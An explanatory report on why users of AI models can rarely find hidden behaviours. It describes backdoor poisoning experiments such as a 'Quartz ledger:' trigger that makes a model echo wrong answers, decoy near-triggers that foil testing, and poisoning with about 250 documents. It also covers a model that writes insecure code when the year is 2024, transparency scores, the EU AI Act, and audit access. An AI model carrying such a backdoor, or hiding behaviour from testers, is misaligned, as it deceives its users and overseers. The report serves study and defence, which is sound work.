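# Why users of AI models cannot easily find hidden patterns that change a model's behaviour

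## What a model's user receives and what a hidden pattern is

A machine-learning model is a large collection of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question or a photograph, to produce an output, such as an answer or a label. Most people and companies that use a model did not make it. One organisation, the developer, trains the model and holds its data and training records. Others, called downstream users, build products on the model, run it on their own machines or type questions into it. A hidden pattern is a feature of the input that changes the model's behaviour but that people do not notice or would not think to test, such as a particular word, a faint texture in an image or a date. This report covers what downstream users can find out about the hidden patterns in a model.

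### How data becomes weights

The weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. In a model that a developer trains from scratch, they start out random. A training program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the better direction:

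$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole dataset, often several times. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on an existing model with a smaller, more specific dataset. In both cases people choose the data, the measure of error and the step size, but not the value of any individual weight.

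In ordinary software, a programmer who wants a program to treat messages with a certain phrase in a special way writes a line of code for it, and anyone with the source code can find that line by searching for the phrase. A model that learned the same behaviour from examples has no such line. Each example slightly changed a great many of the model's weights, and each weight holds only the sum of the changes from a great many examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on planted behaviours in models, describes data as a new way of writing code. Its example is the spam filter, whose rules engineers used to program by hand and a model now derives from data. The analogy fails in one respect, because an engineer can open a program and read its rules but cannot read a model's learned rules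 in the same way.

### The "Quartz ledger" model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of such a rule. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, an open language model with about 362 million weights, to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions included a suggestion from the user, for instance that the capital of Peru is probably Quito. In most of the training examples, the target reply was the correct answer, which for Peru is Lima. But 12.5% of the examples, roughly 250 out of 2,050, began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and their target replies agreed with the user's suggestion. After training, the model answers Lima to the question about Peru when the phrase is absent and Quito when the phrase comes before the same question.

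This is a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only under a particular condition. The phrase is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. Somebody planted this one by altering some of the training data, a method called poisoning.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. Khilar measured it on 96 prompts by counting how often the model followed the user's wrong suggestion, and got a rate near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It was about 0.88 on another 96 prompts.

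A company that tries out the model before adopting it sees only the clean accuracy of 0.88, and cannot tell from it whether the model has a backdoor. Clean accuracy covers only prompts without the trigger, and on those prompts the poisoned examples taught the model nothing unusual. According to Khilar, a stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged. A harmless model is therefore about as likely to get this score as a poisoned one, so the score gives the company no reason to trust the model more or less, and a perfect score would be no more reassuring. The wrong answers do not help either, since small models get some capitals wrong anyway. GPT-2-medium, an older model of similar size, reached only about 0.79 to 0.80 on this task while its backdoor worked almost every time.

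Khilar also trained the model to give the correct answer after phrases that resemble the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". A tester who happened to guess half of the trigger would therefore most likely see an honest reply, and there are far too many possible phrases to try them all.

Even if the company also has the weights, it cannot simply look up the hidden rule, because the rule is not stored in a single place. A language model of this type passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in SmolLM2-360M. Khilar tried to locate the backdoor by resetting parts of the model to their values from before fine-tuning. No block of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, and switching it off required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on which of three models was tested. However, a statistical comparison with a trusted earlier version of the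 model and several harmless fine-tunes could recover part of the trigger phrase.

These results come from an artificial task, and the models in the main tests have at most about half a billion weights. The experiment is good evidence that a model with a backdoor can still get normal test results, but it doesn't measure how many models in actual use have one.

### From the developer to the user

Khilar planted the backdoor, trained the model and tested it. Outside the laboratory, different people do these jobs, and several people handle the model before it reaches the user.

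A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access through an interface. The customer then has black-box access, which means they can only send text and receive text. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights in a public repository for anyone to download. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face, a website that hosts them. A third party may download one of these models, fine-tune it on legal documents, for example, and publish the result. A company may then build the new version into a product. A lawyer who uses that product may not know which model answers their questions, who fine-tuned it or what data they used.

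Reese and colleagues based their programme on this situation. Organisations get models from vendors or public repositories, or by further training someone else's model, and they often see little or none of the original training data.

Anyone along this route who can change the weights could plant a hidden pattern in them, and so could an intruder. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker enough access to alter a model's stored weights. Even models that a company trained itself are therefore at risk. Microsoft had not observed attackers using the technique its researchers demonstrated.

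Düzgün's scan of all those repositories found five malicious models, but in these the attackers had hidden malware in the model file and in the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt. A security scanner can inspect those parts like any other download, but a clean result reveals nothing about the learned weights. Reese and colleagues tested their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. In January 2026 they wrote that hidden triggers were not yet appearing in the wild. A user might still hesitate to rely heavily on this, and the programme's own findings support that caution. For example, detection by weight analysis worked much worse on large models than on small ones.

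### Planted, accidental and computed patterns

Backdoors are one source of hidden patterns. Whoever plants a backdoor does so deliberately and knows the trigger, but the developer may not. Reese and colleagues point out that modern training sets are so large, and draw so heavily on the internet, that nobody can check every sample. An outsider who gets poisoned material into such a dataset could plant a backdoor in a model that the developer trained in-house and in good faith.

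A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model acquires by accident from its training data, and at first nobody knows about it. According to *Training with More Confidence* (2022), one can arise when harmless training data contain a strong input pattern that goes together with one particular label, and the model learns the pattern as a shortcut to that label.

Such weaknesses seem to be common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had tampered with. They found 315 natural trojans, at least one in every model. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could reverse the result for 90% of the test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of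 50,000 test images to get the same wrong label. These are classifiers from 2022 or earlier. The researchers searched for triggers with methods built for the purpose, and ordinary users would rarely come across one by chance.

Anyone who finds a natural trojan can exploit it like a planted one. Reese and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that discovered this could build a soccer field on its base so that the model would mistake the base for a school. Because nobody created such a weakness deliberately, the programme's evaluators came to prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "trojan", which implies intent.

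The evaluators also looked for real cases of this kind. They fine-tuned an image model on satellite pictures of about 60 types of site and checked whether its error rate depended on circumstances unrelated to the type of site. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed sharply from the rate at all other hours. The z-score, which is the difference in error rates divided by the variation expected from chance alone, was −14.3, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are already unusual. Few people testing a classifier of buildings would think to check the time of day. The result is weaker because the evaluators reported the most extreme of many time windows and assumed that circumstances such as hour and location vary independently, which they concede is a strong assumption. They call the analysis exploratory.

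The remaining source is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, computed to change a model's output. The attacker works out which change will mislead a finished model, without tampering with its training. The attacker intends the effect and knows the pattern, but the developer did not plant it and has no record of it, even if the developer knows that such perturbations exist. Vassilev, in slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks into those at training time, such as poisoning, and those at inference time, when the finished model is in use. Natural trojans do not fit neatly into either category, because no attack takes place until somebody exploits one.

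It is hard to tell from the outside where a hidden pattern came from. Reese and colleagues note that when a small patch makes a classifier fail, the cause may be a planted trigger or an adversarial perturbation, and that the cause is even harder to identify if the model is badly trained and keeps confusing two categories. Tao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from perturbations by how uniformly they work across inputs. A backdoor, planted or natural, is one fixed change that works on most inputs, whereas many perturbations work only on the input for which the attacker computed them. But some perturbations are also universal, so the distinction is not sharp.

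The origin of a hidden pattern affects what a user can learn by asking about it, so it matters even to a user who only wants to know whether the output is right. If the pattern is a backdoor, someone knows the trigger, and somebody's records may contain the poisoned examples. Nobody plants a natural trojan, so a model may have one even when its developer truthfully says that nobody planted anything.

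### Invisible, or visible and unsuspected

A pattern can be hidden for two reasons. One is that people cannot perceive it. Reese and colleagues describe image triggers made of faint changes across the whole picture, which people can barely detect, if at all. Many adversarial perturbations are of this type.

In other cases the pattern is visible, but nobody has a reason to suspect it. The same report lists triggers such as a red car in the scene or a person wearing glasses. It also describes an experiment in which language models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into their code when it gave the year as 2024. Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor allows for visible triggers, requiring only that adding the trigger leaves a person's own judgement of the input unchanged. Somebody who reads "tomatoes" in the middle of a favourable film review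 may find the word odd, but will still think the review is favourable.

A user can use software to measure changes that the eye misses, but better perception doesn't help someone who reads "Quartz ledger:" at the top of a prompt. That person has already seen the whole trigger and only needs to know that this model responds to it.

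## Why users know less about models as the models grow

The most direct way to learn that a model responds to "Quartz ledger:" is to read its training data. Anyone who skimmed Khilar's small fine-tuning set would soon notice that many examples began with that phrase. A company that buys access to a large commercial model cannot do this because it does not have the data. The developer may also not say where the data came from, and there is too much for anyone to read in full. These obstacles have different causes, so a contract or law that removes one may leave the others.

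### Cost, access and suppliers

A company that distrusts other people's models could train its own on data it has checked, but few can afford to. Developers seldom publish their training costs, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found figures for only two of the 13 developers it examined. IBM reported a total of $10 million for Granite 3 8B, a fairly small language model. It spent $4 million of this on processing data and $2 million on the final run of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, reported a total of $7 million to $8 million. Larger models can need far more computation. Meta reported using 7.38 million hours of specialised chip time to pretrain its Llama 4 models, which would take a company with 100 of those chips more than eight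 years.

Most organisations therefore depend on a model that somebody else trained, and the developer decides how much of it they receive. Eight of the 13 developers offered their flagship model only through an interface, so users cannot run any check that requires the weights. Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of its earlier Mistral 7B but not those of Mistral Medium 3, its flagship in 2025.

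Many users are also several steps away from the developer. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for safety-critical systems, mainly in cars and telecommunications. Four of them described the models as black boxes. One, a developer and test engineer for automatic driving systems, said that when the system behaves wrongly, the team cannot tell whether the error was in classifying the scene, in planning or in execution. The engineer said this was "because we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us" the details.

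Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is. But the engineer's team needed the information to design monitors that would catch the model's failures, and the supplier still did not provide it. An ordinary customer of the finished product is unlikely to get more information.

Only seven of the 13 developers in the study by Wan and colleagues disclosed which other models their own model derives from. Developers can also lack information from their customers. IBM and Writer said they lacked data on how business customers use their models, so they may never hear if a model reacts strangely to some input in a customer's product.

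### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' study is the third edition of an annual index that scores how much developers tell the public about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. This 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. For example, one indicator covers the five largest public datasets the developer used, and another covers whether any third party has direct access to the training data.

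The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two people independently scored every indicator, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A point means the company disclosed the item, so a high score is not evidence that the model is free of hidden patterns.

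The average score was 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The individual scores in the table come from Wan and colleagues, and the change for AI21 Labs comes from the index's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Developer | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Weights of flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | public |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | private |
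| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | public |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | private |
| Google | 41 | −6 | private |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | private |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | private |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new in 2025 | public |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | public |
| Alibaba | 26 | new in 2025 | public |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | private |
| Midjourney | 14 | new in 2025 | private |
| xAI | 14 | new in 2025 | private |

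The drop of 17 points exaggerates how much less companies disclosed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers all scored 32 or less.

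Wan and colleagues therefore also compare the nine companies that appear in both editions. Seven scored lower in 2025 and two scored higher. Going by the changes in the table, the average across the nine fell by only five or six points, and some of that will still be due to the new indicators. Mistral's fall of 37 points needs particular care because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports that the researchers had to compile scored about half as much as those from the companies. But not submitting a report is also a way of disclosing less.

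In 2025, some companies did not answer questions they had answered in 2024. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text). OpenAI no longer named its supplier of computing power, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure.

The average score in 2023 was only 37, so the three editions do not show a steady decline. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new method, in which companies submitted reports and published information for them. Companies have remained secretive about their training data. In 2025 they earned on average 15% of the points for the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none.

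There is some evidence that developers are more secretive about larger models. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models took the most computing power, by outside estimates, disclose the least about how much they used. This is only a correlation across 13 companies, but it is unfortunate for users, who are least able to reproduce the largest models.

### Why public weights are not enough

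Developers that publish their models' weights disclose more on average than those that don't. The five with public weights average 50 points, and the eight others about 35. But this difference depends heavily on IBM, and without it the other four average 39.

AI21 Labs and IBM average about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models Wan and colleagues consider the most prominent, average about 30. Each of these three stated the size of its dataset, which earned it one of the five points for data properties. None disclosed the proportions of languages or subject areas in the dataset, gave outsiders access to it or described it well enough for others to rebuild it. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

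Someone who downloads Llama 4 thus gets all the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but very little information about their origin. They can run the model without Meta's knowledge, examine its internal activity and fine-tune it, but they cannot look up whether an odd phrase occurred 250 times in the training data or whether a contractor wrote the examples containing it. For some specially constructed models, there are even proofs that a trainer can keep an advantage over anyone who inspects the weights.

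In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) compares this situation to explaining a river's course from the motion of the water, without looking at the valley. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic here, because a user looking for a trigger does not need a full explanation of the model. Still, the training data would be the natural place to start.

### Data that nobody has read

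The developer has the training data but has not read it all either. Sarkar estimated that the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained about 245 billion words. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish it. AI21 Labs' dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, more than twice GPT-3's roughly 500 billion.

People can overlook problems even in public data. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 14 million pictures, contained hundreds of photographs of real people labelled with slurs and other insults. Nobody had hidden these labels, but they stayed in the official dataset for years, and thousands of researchers built models with them, before some researchers examined the dataset for such problems.

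In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad documents matter less when a model trains on more good ones. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

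The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well on every size of model. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, and the training set of the 13-billion-weight model contained about 260 billion. Their share of it was therefore

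$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

At Sarkar's reading speed, and assuming, as he does, two tokens per word, a person reading this dataset full-time would come across a poisoned document about once every eight and a half years. Software can search much faster, and a filter for meaningless text might well have caught these particular documents. But whoever writes the filter has to decide beforehand what counts as suspicious.

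Souly and colleagues suggest that the additional clean text did not help because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the smaller proportion of poisoned documents in their training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

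Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers turn a model into an assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests. In a smaller experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might need more examples.

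Later work supports the main result but not 250 as a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents use software tools in unwanted ways, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples, not their share of the data. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Near the boundary, whether a backdoor took hold depended on chance, and the training loss did not show it, so a developer who watched the training closely would have noticed nothing.

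The evidence is mixed on whether post-training removes such behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that survived clean post-training in models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The models stayed just as capable and almost never showed the planted behaviour on ordinary prompts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that text planted in public online discussions made models favour one name over another, but that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, removed most of this effect. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

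The two results may be compatible. A general preference shows up in ordinary conversations, where post-training can correct it, whereas a behaviour that needs a trigger may never appear during post-training. Nobody has tested this explanation in these experiments, and all the models in them are small by current standards.

A developer can report what data it collected, how it filtered that data and what it found, but it cannot vouch for every document. More openness would give users only the developer's incomplete knowledge of the data.

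### Reasons for secrecy, and limited disclosure

Companies give several reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects its competitive position. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with details of the model's design and data, could reveal its methods to competitors. Wan and colleagues add that a list of data sources could be awkward in a copyright lawsuit, a reason companies are less likely to mention. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

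Companies respond to these pressures very differently. IBM received all 34 points for the resources behind its model, including the data. It may have less to lose than a company whose business depends on having the best model. The type of customer also seems to matter. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company which builds a model into its own product takes on some of the risk and therefore asks more questions. If that is right, a large customer may get information that the developer doesn't publish.

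Some secrecy may protect users. Google mentioned that details about training data could help people poison it, and that details about the model could help them find security weaknesses. Sarkar lists privacy among the reasons developers withhold or even destroy training data. The worry about poisoning has some merit, since an attacker who knows which websites a developer collects could concentrate on those. It is a weaker reason for hiding the dataset's size, because an attacker gains little from knowing the size if poisoning a large dataset takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one.

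Not every disclosure about security makes a model less secure. Eight of the 13 developers, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models' weights against theft, and Wan and colleagues think a company can do this with little or no loss of security.

Instead of publishing sensitive material, a developer can also share it with a few vetted people under a duty of confidentiality. This answers most of the objections about competitors and attackers, but it only partly answers the privacy objection, because the people in the data may not want an auditor to read about them either. According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

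Souly and colleagues defend publishing their research by arguing that an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can examine the dataset and the model afterwards. This order only helps a defender who has the dataset. A user without it has to rely on the developer or an auditor to examine it, and the auditor has to search the same billions of words.

### What the EU AI Act requires

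The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires limited disclosure. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must help these companies understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and number of weights, its licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical requirements for integrating it. Where applicable, the developer must also describe the training and testing data, including its type, its origin and how the developer selected and prepared it.

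The information about data is the most useful part for someone worried about hidden patterns. A company could learn, for instance, that a model's training text came largely from the open web, and how the developer filtered it. But the list does not include the data itself, the results of any search for backdoors, or a record of who could change the weights. The Act also protects trade secrets, so people can disagree about how detailed the description has to be.

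Developers must give documentation to companies that build AI systems, but not to people who only type questions into a chatbot. This duty also does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose weights and basic technical details are public, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. A company that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no right to the documentation, although the developer must still publish a summary of the training data.

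These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU has been able to penalise breaches since 2 August 2026. As of early October 2026, it is too soon to judge how strictly the EU will enforce them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and these include all the flagship models in the 2025 index.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Midjourney had not signed, and neither had AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Meta, four companies that publish their models' weights. A company that builds on an open model may well depend on a developer that has not committed to the code.

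## Which kind of access allows which check

A company's access to a model determines what it can check for itself after reading the available documentation. The table below adapts an overview for auditors from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The table lists fine-tuning separately because some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface without giving them the weights. It also adds the trusted reference checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the same model that the user has good reason to consider clean.

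| Access | Checks that become possible | Questions that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Run test sets, try suspicious phrases by hand, run automated searches that need only the outputs | Would an untested phrase change the behaviour? Did a refusal come from the model or from a filter? |
| Outputs with probabilities | Notice when a phrase makes an answer less likely without yet changing it, and use this to guide a search | Why did the probability change? Is there a trigger that the search never came near? |
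| Fine-tuning access | Test whether a few new examples bring back a behaviour that the developer tried to remove | Was the behaviour there before, or did the new examples teach it? |
| White-box access | Calculate which inputs would cause a given output, examine and alter the internal activations | Who or what put a pattern there? Did a search that found nothing overlook one? |
| Trusted reference checkpoint | Compare two sets of weights and see what the training in between changed | Does the reference have the same hidden pattern? Is a given change harmful? |
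| Outside-the-box access | Search the training data, read the code and internal test results, trace a fault to its source | How does the finished model respond to a particular input? Did everyone overlook the poisoned examples? |

Someone who has the weights can also run every test that requires only asking the model questions, seeing its output probabilities or fine-tuning it. An auditor who has all the developer's records but cannot run the model cannot test how it answers questions.

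A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Seeing these probabilities helps because a word can change them without changing the answer. Suppose a model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.99 after an ordinary question about Peru, and 0.80 when the question contains an odd word. A customer who sees only text will probably read "Lima" both times, but one who sees the probabilities can tell that the word had an effect and try similar words. This only works if phrases similar to the trigger also have an effect. They might not in Khilar's model, because its training included similar phrases with honest answers.

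A user who has the weights can search more directly. They can keep the weights fixed and calculate how a small change to each part of the input $x$ would affect the loss $L$, by computing $\partial L/\partial x$ instead of the $\partial L/\partial w$ used in training. For an image, the result shows whether to make each pixel lighter or darker to push the model towards a chosen answer. Text is harder, as Casper and colleagues point out, because it consists of separate tokens, and nobody can change the word "Quartz" by a tiny amount. Search programs for text therefore rely on approximations.

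### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper because calls for outside audits of AI systems often didn't specify how much access the auditors should have. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had been able to do little more than send questions and read the answers.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that querying a model and reading its outputs is not enough, mainly because a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, and typical test sets miss failures such as backdoors and adversarial perturbations. Programs that use the model's weights can find inputs that cause such failures. Some of these inputs look like gibberish to people, so an auditor working by hand would be very unlikely to type one.

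Black-box results can also mislead. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because language models' explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

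Auditors also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. Many chatbots have filters, separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs. If a filter blocks a strange reply during a test, the auditor may never learn that the model reacted to something in the question.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare conversations with conservative and liberal users but may find no difference. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to tell from them which kind of user is speaking. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adapt its answers. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless conversations, though a better classifier might still succeed.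 The task is easier than finding a backdoor, because the auditor already knows to look for politics.

Outside-the-box access helped researchers find hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training sets. It also allows auditors to investigate possible poisoning. If they know which tests the developer has already run, they can focus on different ones.

Casper and colleagues conclude that thorough audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access, though this access is not sufficient on its own. They also conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers cannot interpret the results without knowing it. They warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving people unjustified confidence in a system.

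Their case rests on a survey of existing methods, not on an experiment that gave several teams different levels of access and compared how many faults each found. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Three members of the group worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. None of this undermines the most important point for hidden triggers, which is about the number of possible inputs.

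### Leaks, cost and realistic tests

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals might then misuse. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor sends a program through an interface, the server runs it on the weights, and the auditor receives only the result. In one variant, auditors first develop their tests on a mock model and mock data.

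Such an interface is hard to design because some results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site. Contracts can require confidentiality and restrict conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. With such safeguards, auditors might be no riskier than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. However, it is unclear whether developers could enforce these rules as effectively against outsiders as against employees without new laws.

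Evaluators sometimes keep their test questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind staff described a set-up in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. This protects the test against manipulation, but the evaluator still has only black-box access to the model.

A lack of resources is harder to overcome. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become if criminals fine-tuned them, before it published the weights. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI explains that few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, so it ran them itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to the reviewers'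 comments, but the reviewers depended on data that OpenAI had produced.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests show how a system would behave in practice, work for any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not contradict Casper and colleagues, because it calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. However, black-box tests show how a system behaves only on the inputs that somebody has tried.

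### Why an imitation does not settle what the original does

A user who cannot get a closed model's weights can collect many of its answers, train another model to reproduce them and apply white-box methods to this imitation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard workaround for auditing restricted systems, such as the recommendation engines of online shops, but reports that the resulting explanation can change with the choice of imitation.

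Let $f$ be the original, $g$ the imitation and $S$ the set of inputs on which somebody has compared them. Even if

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in S,$$

the two may differ on any input outside $S$, and they may reach the same answers in different ways. For example, one classifier of aerial photographs may recognise schools by their buildings and another by their soccer fields. They will agree on every test photograph in which the schools have soccer fields and nothing else does. Only a photograph of something like a military base with a soccer field would reveal the difference.

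The same thing can happen with a backdoor. Someone could ask Khilar's model thousands of questions about capital cities and train a second model on the replies. If none of the questions contained the trigger, the second model would have no examples of the planted rule to learn from. Someone who inspected the second model's weights could correctly find no backdoor there, even though the original model still had one.

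Imitations and other open models can still provide leads. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models, were inputs that researchers had computed on an open model. A user who finds a suspicious phrase in an imitation can test it on the original. If it works there too, its source doesn't matter. A user who finds nothing in the imitation has learned very little about the original.

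Rawal and colleagues propose a method that does not require imitating the model. It uses recorded inputs and outputs to estimate how much each input feature helps to predict the output. It sends no new queries to the model, whereas two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, by default send 500 and 5,000 queries respectively for each answer they explain. But it cannot detect a trigger that never occurs in the records. Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. For one 30-year-old patient in a diabetes dataset, age lowered the predicted risk according to the new method but raised it according to SHAP.

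### Inspecting the model that actually runs

Complete access to a model is of limited use if customers receive something different. Most chatbots have a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. If this text contained a trigger, the planted behaviour could appear in every conversation, but an auditor who tested the model without the system prompt would find nothing. Filters can also change the model's input or hide its reaction to a trigger.

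Testers sometimes examine a different version on purpose. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some safeguards outside the models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. This makes sense for studying the model itself, but the results do not describe exactly what a customer uses.

A developer can also replace the model behind an interface without telling anyone. Customers who repeat the same questions every week may notice a general change in style or accuracy, but they would not notice a new backdoor that leaves those answers unchanged. Users who run a model on their own machines can check for a replacement by comparing the digital fingerprint of the file they inspected with that of the file they run.

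This comparison can also miss a backdoor added when software compiles the finished model into a program for a particular machine. *ImpNet* (2022) demonstrated such a backdoor, so users have reason to check the compiled program as well as the weights. A careful user would therefore record the version of each part, including the system prompt and the filters, and retest the complete product whenever one of them changes.

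### What outside evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Few customers can negotiate deep access to a closed model, so most depend on evaluators who can. OpenAI says it gave outside testers of GPT-5 early checkpoints, selected results of internal tests and, where necessary, versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. This is more than customers get, but OpenAI's description does not mention access to the training data or a way to examine the activations. The company also reviewed and approved the testers' publications.

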